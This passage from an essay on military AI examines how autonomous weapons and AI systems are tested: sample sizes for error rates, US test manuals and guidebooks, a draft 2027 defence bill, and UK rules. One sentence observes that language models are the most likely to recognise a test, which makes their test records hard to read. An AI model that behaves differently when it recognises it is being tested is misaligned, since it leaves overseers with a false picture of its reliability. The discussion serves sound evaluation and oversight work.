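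But establishing a good average takes a lot of evidence. Testers would need about 2,300 missions with each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1 and 2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The missions would also have to resemble future ones. If the weapon's error rate rose to 3 per cent on half of its missions because the enemy adapted, its average would be 2 per cent and it would lose its advantage. Roff and Danks's point about changing contexts is therefore an objection to averages too.

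An average is also more useful to a general choosing equipment for 1,000 missions, who cares mostly about the total number of errors, than to a platoon advancing beside the weapon. The platoon has to know where the weapon will go and what it will shoot at in the next five minutes. A low error rate over a whole campaign does little to protect the platoon if the weapon does something effective but unexpected nearby. The reply therefore justifies the decision to buy or deploy a weapon better than it justifies a soldier's trust in it at close range.

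### What US and UK testing rules require

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous hardware and software verification and realistic developmental and operational tests. Developmental tests check, while engineers are still building a system, whether it meets its specifications. Operational tests check whether troops can use it effectively in realistic conditions. The December 2024 manual sets out how operational testers should handle systems with AI.

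Developers and testers share one test set so that both evaluate the model in the same way. Testers also keep a second, independent set that developers don't see, which prevents developers from tuning the model to the final test. This second set must share no cases with the other data sets, represent operations realistically and include conditions unlike those in the training data, so that testers get some evidence of how the model performs in unfamiliar places. If the 2021 Air Force program had been tested on such a set early on, testers might have found its weakness with the second sensor before anybody relied on it.

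The manual also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system reaches the troops. Test plans must record when and how often developers retrain a model, and which versions of the data and software they use. Testers must help detect data drift promptly and support ways to switch off a fielded system or return it to an earlier version. They must also assess how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for. Tests of a system's ability to survive attack must include attempts to deceive the AI or corrupt its data.

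The manual sets no minimum number of trials, so a programme could meet all these requirements with only a handful of results in winter or against a new decoy. This is reasonable because the right number depends on the consequences of failure, and the number needed for a weapon would be wasteful for a maintenance aid. But a commander who hears that a system "passed operational testing" still needs to know how many trials took place in conditions like her own. The manual allows simulation of rare and dangerous conditions, which can cheaply fill gaps in the test record, but this assumes that the simulator resembles reality.

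A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. An update is planned for when test procedures for them mature. The exclusion covers the language models that summarise intelligence and draft plans. A good test record is hardest to interpret for these models, because they are the most likely to recognise a test.

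The US Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and another guidebook, on autonomous systems, that September (Department of Defense, 2025). Both advise on developmental testing but, unlike a directive, do not bind programmes. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 that ordered an update of the weapons directive also requires AI systems to be tested for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

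Congress may turn some of this policy into law. Arms Control Today reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill, which includes provisions on autonomous weapons. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Incident reports would be especially useful because they come from real use, but the Pentagon could estimate reliability from them only if it also counted uses without incidents.

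Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules on dependable AI in Joint Service Publication 936 in November 2024. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, says the publication requires AI systems to be assessed continuously throughout their lives, which includes monitoring their performance and managing their risks. The guide overstates the effect when it says this ensures that autonomous weapons operate reliably, because monitoring detects a loss of reliability only after something has changed, and often only after a failure. For example, if a recogniser starts to miss a new kind of decoy, operators may discover the problem only when a launcher it didn't report fires a missile.
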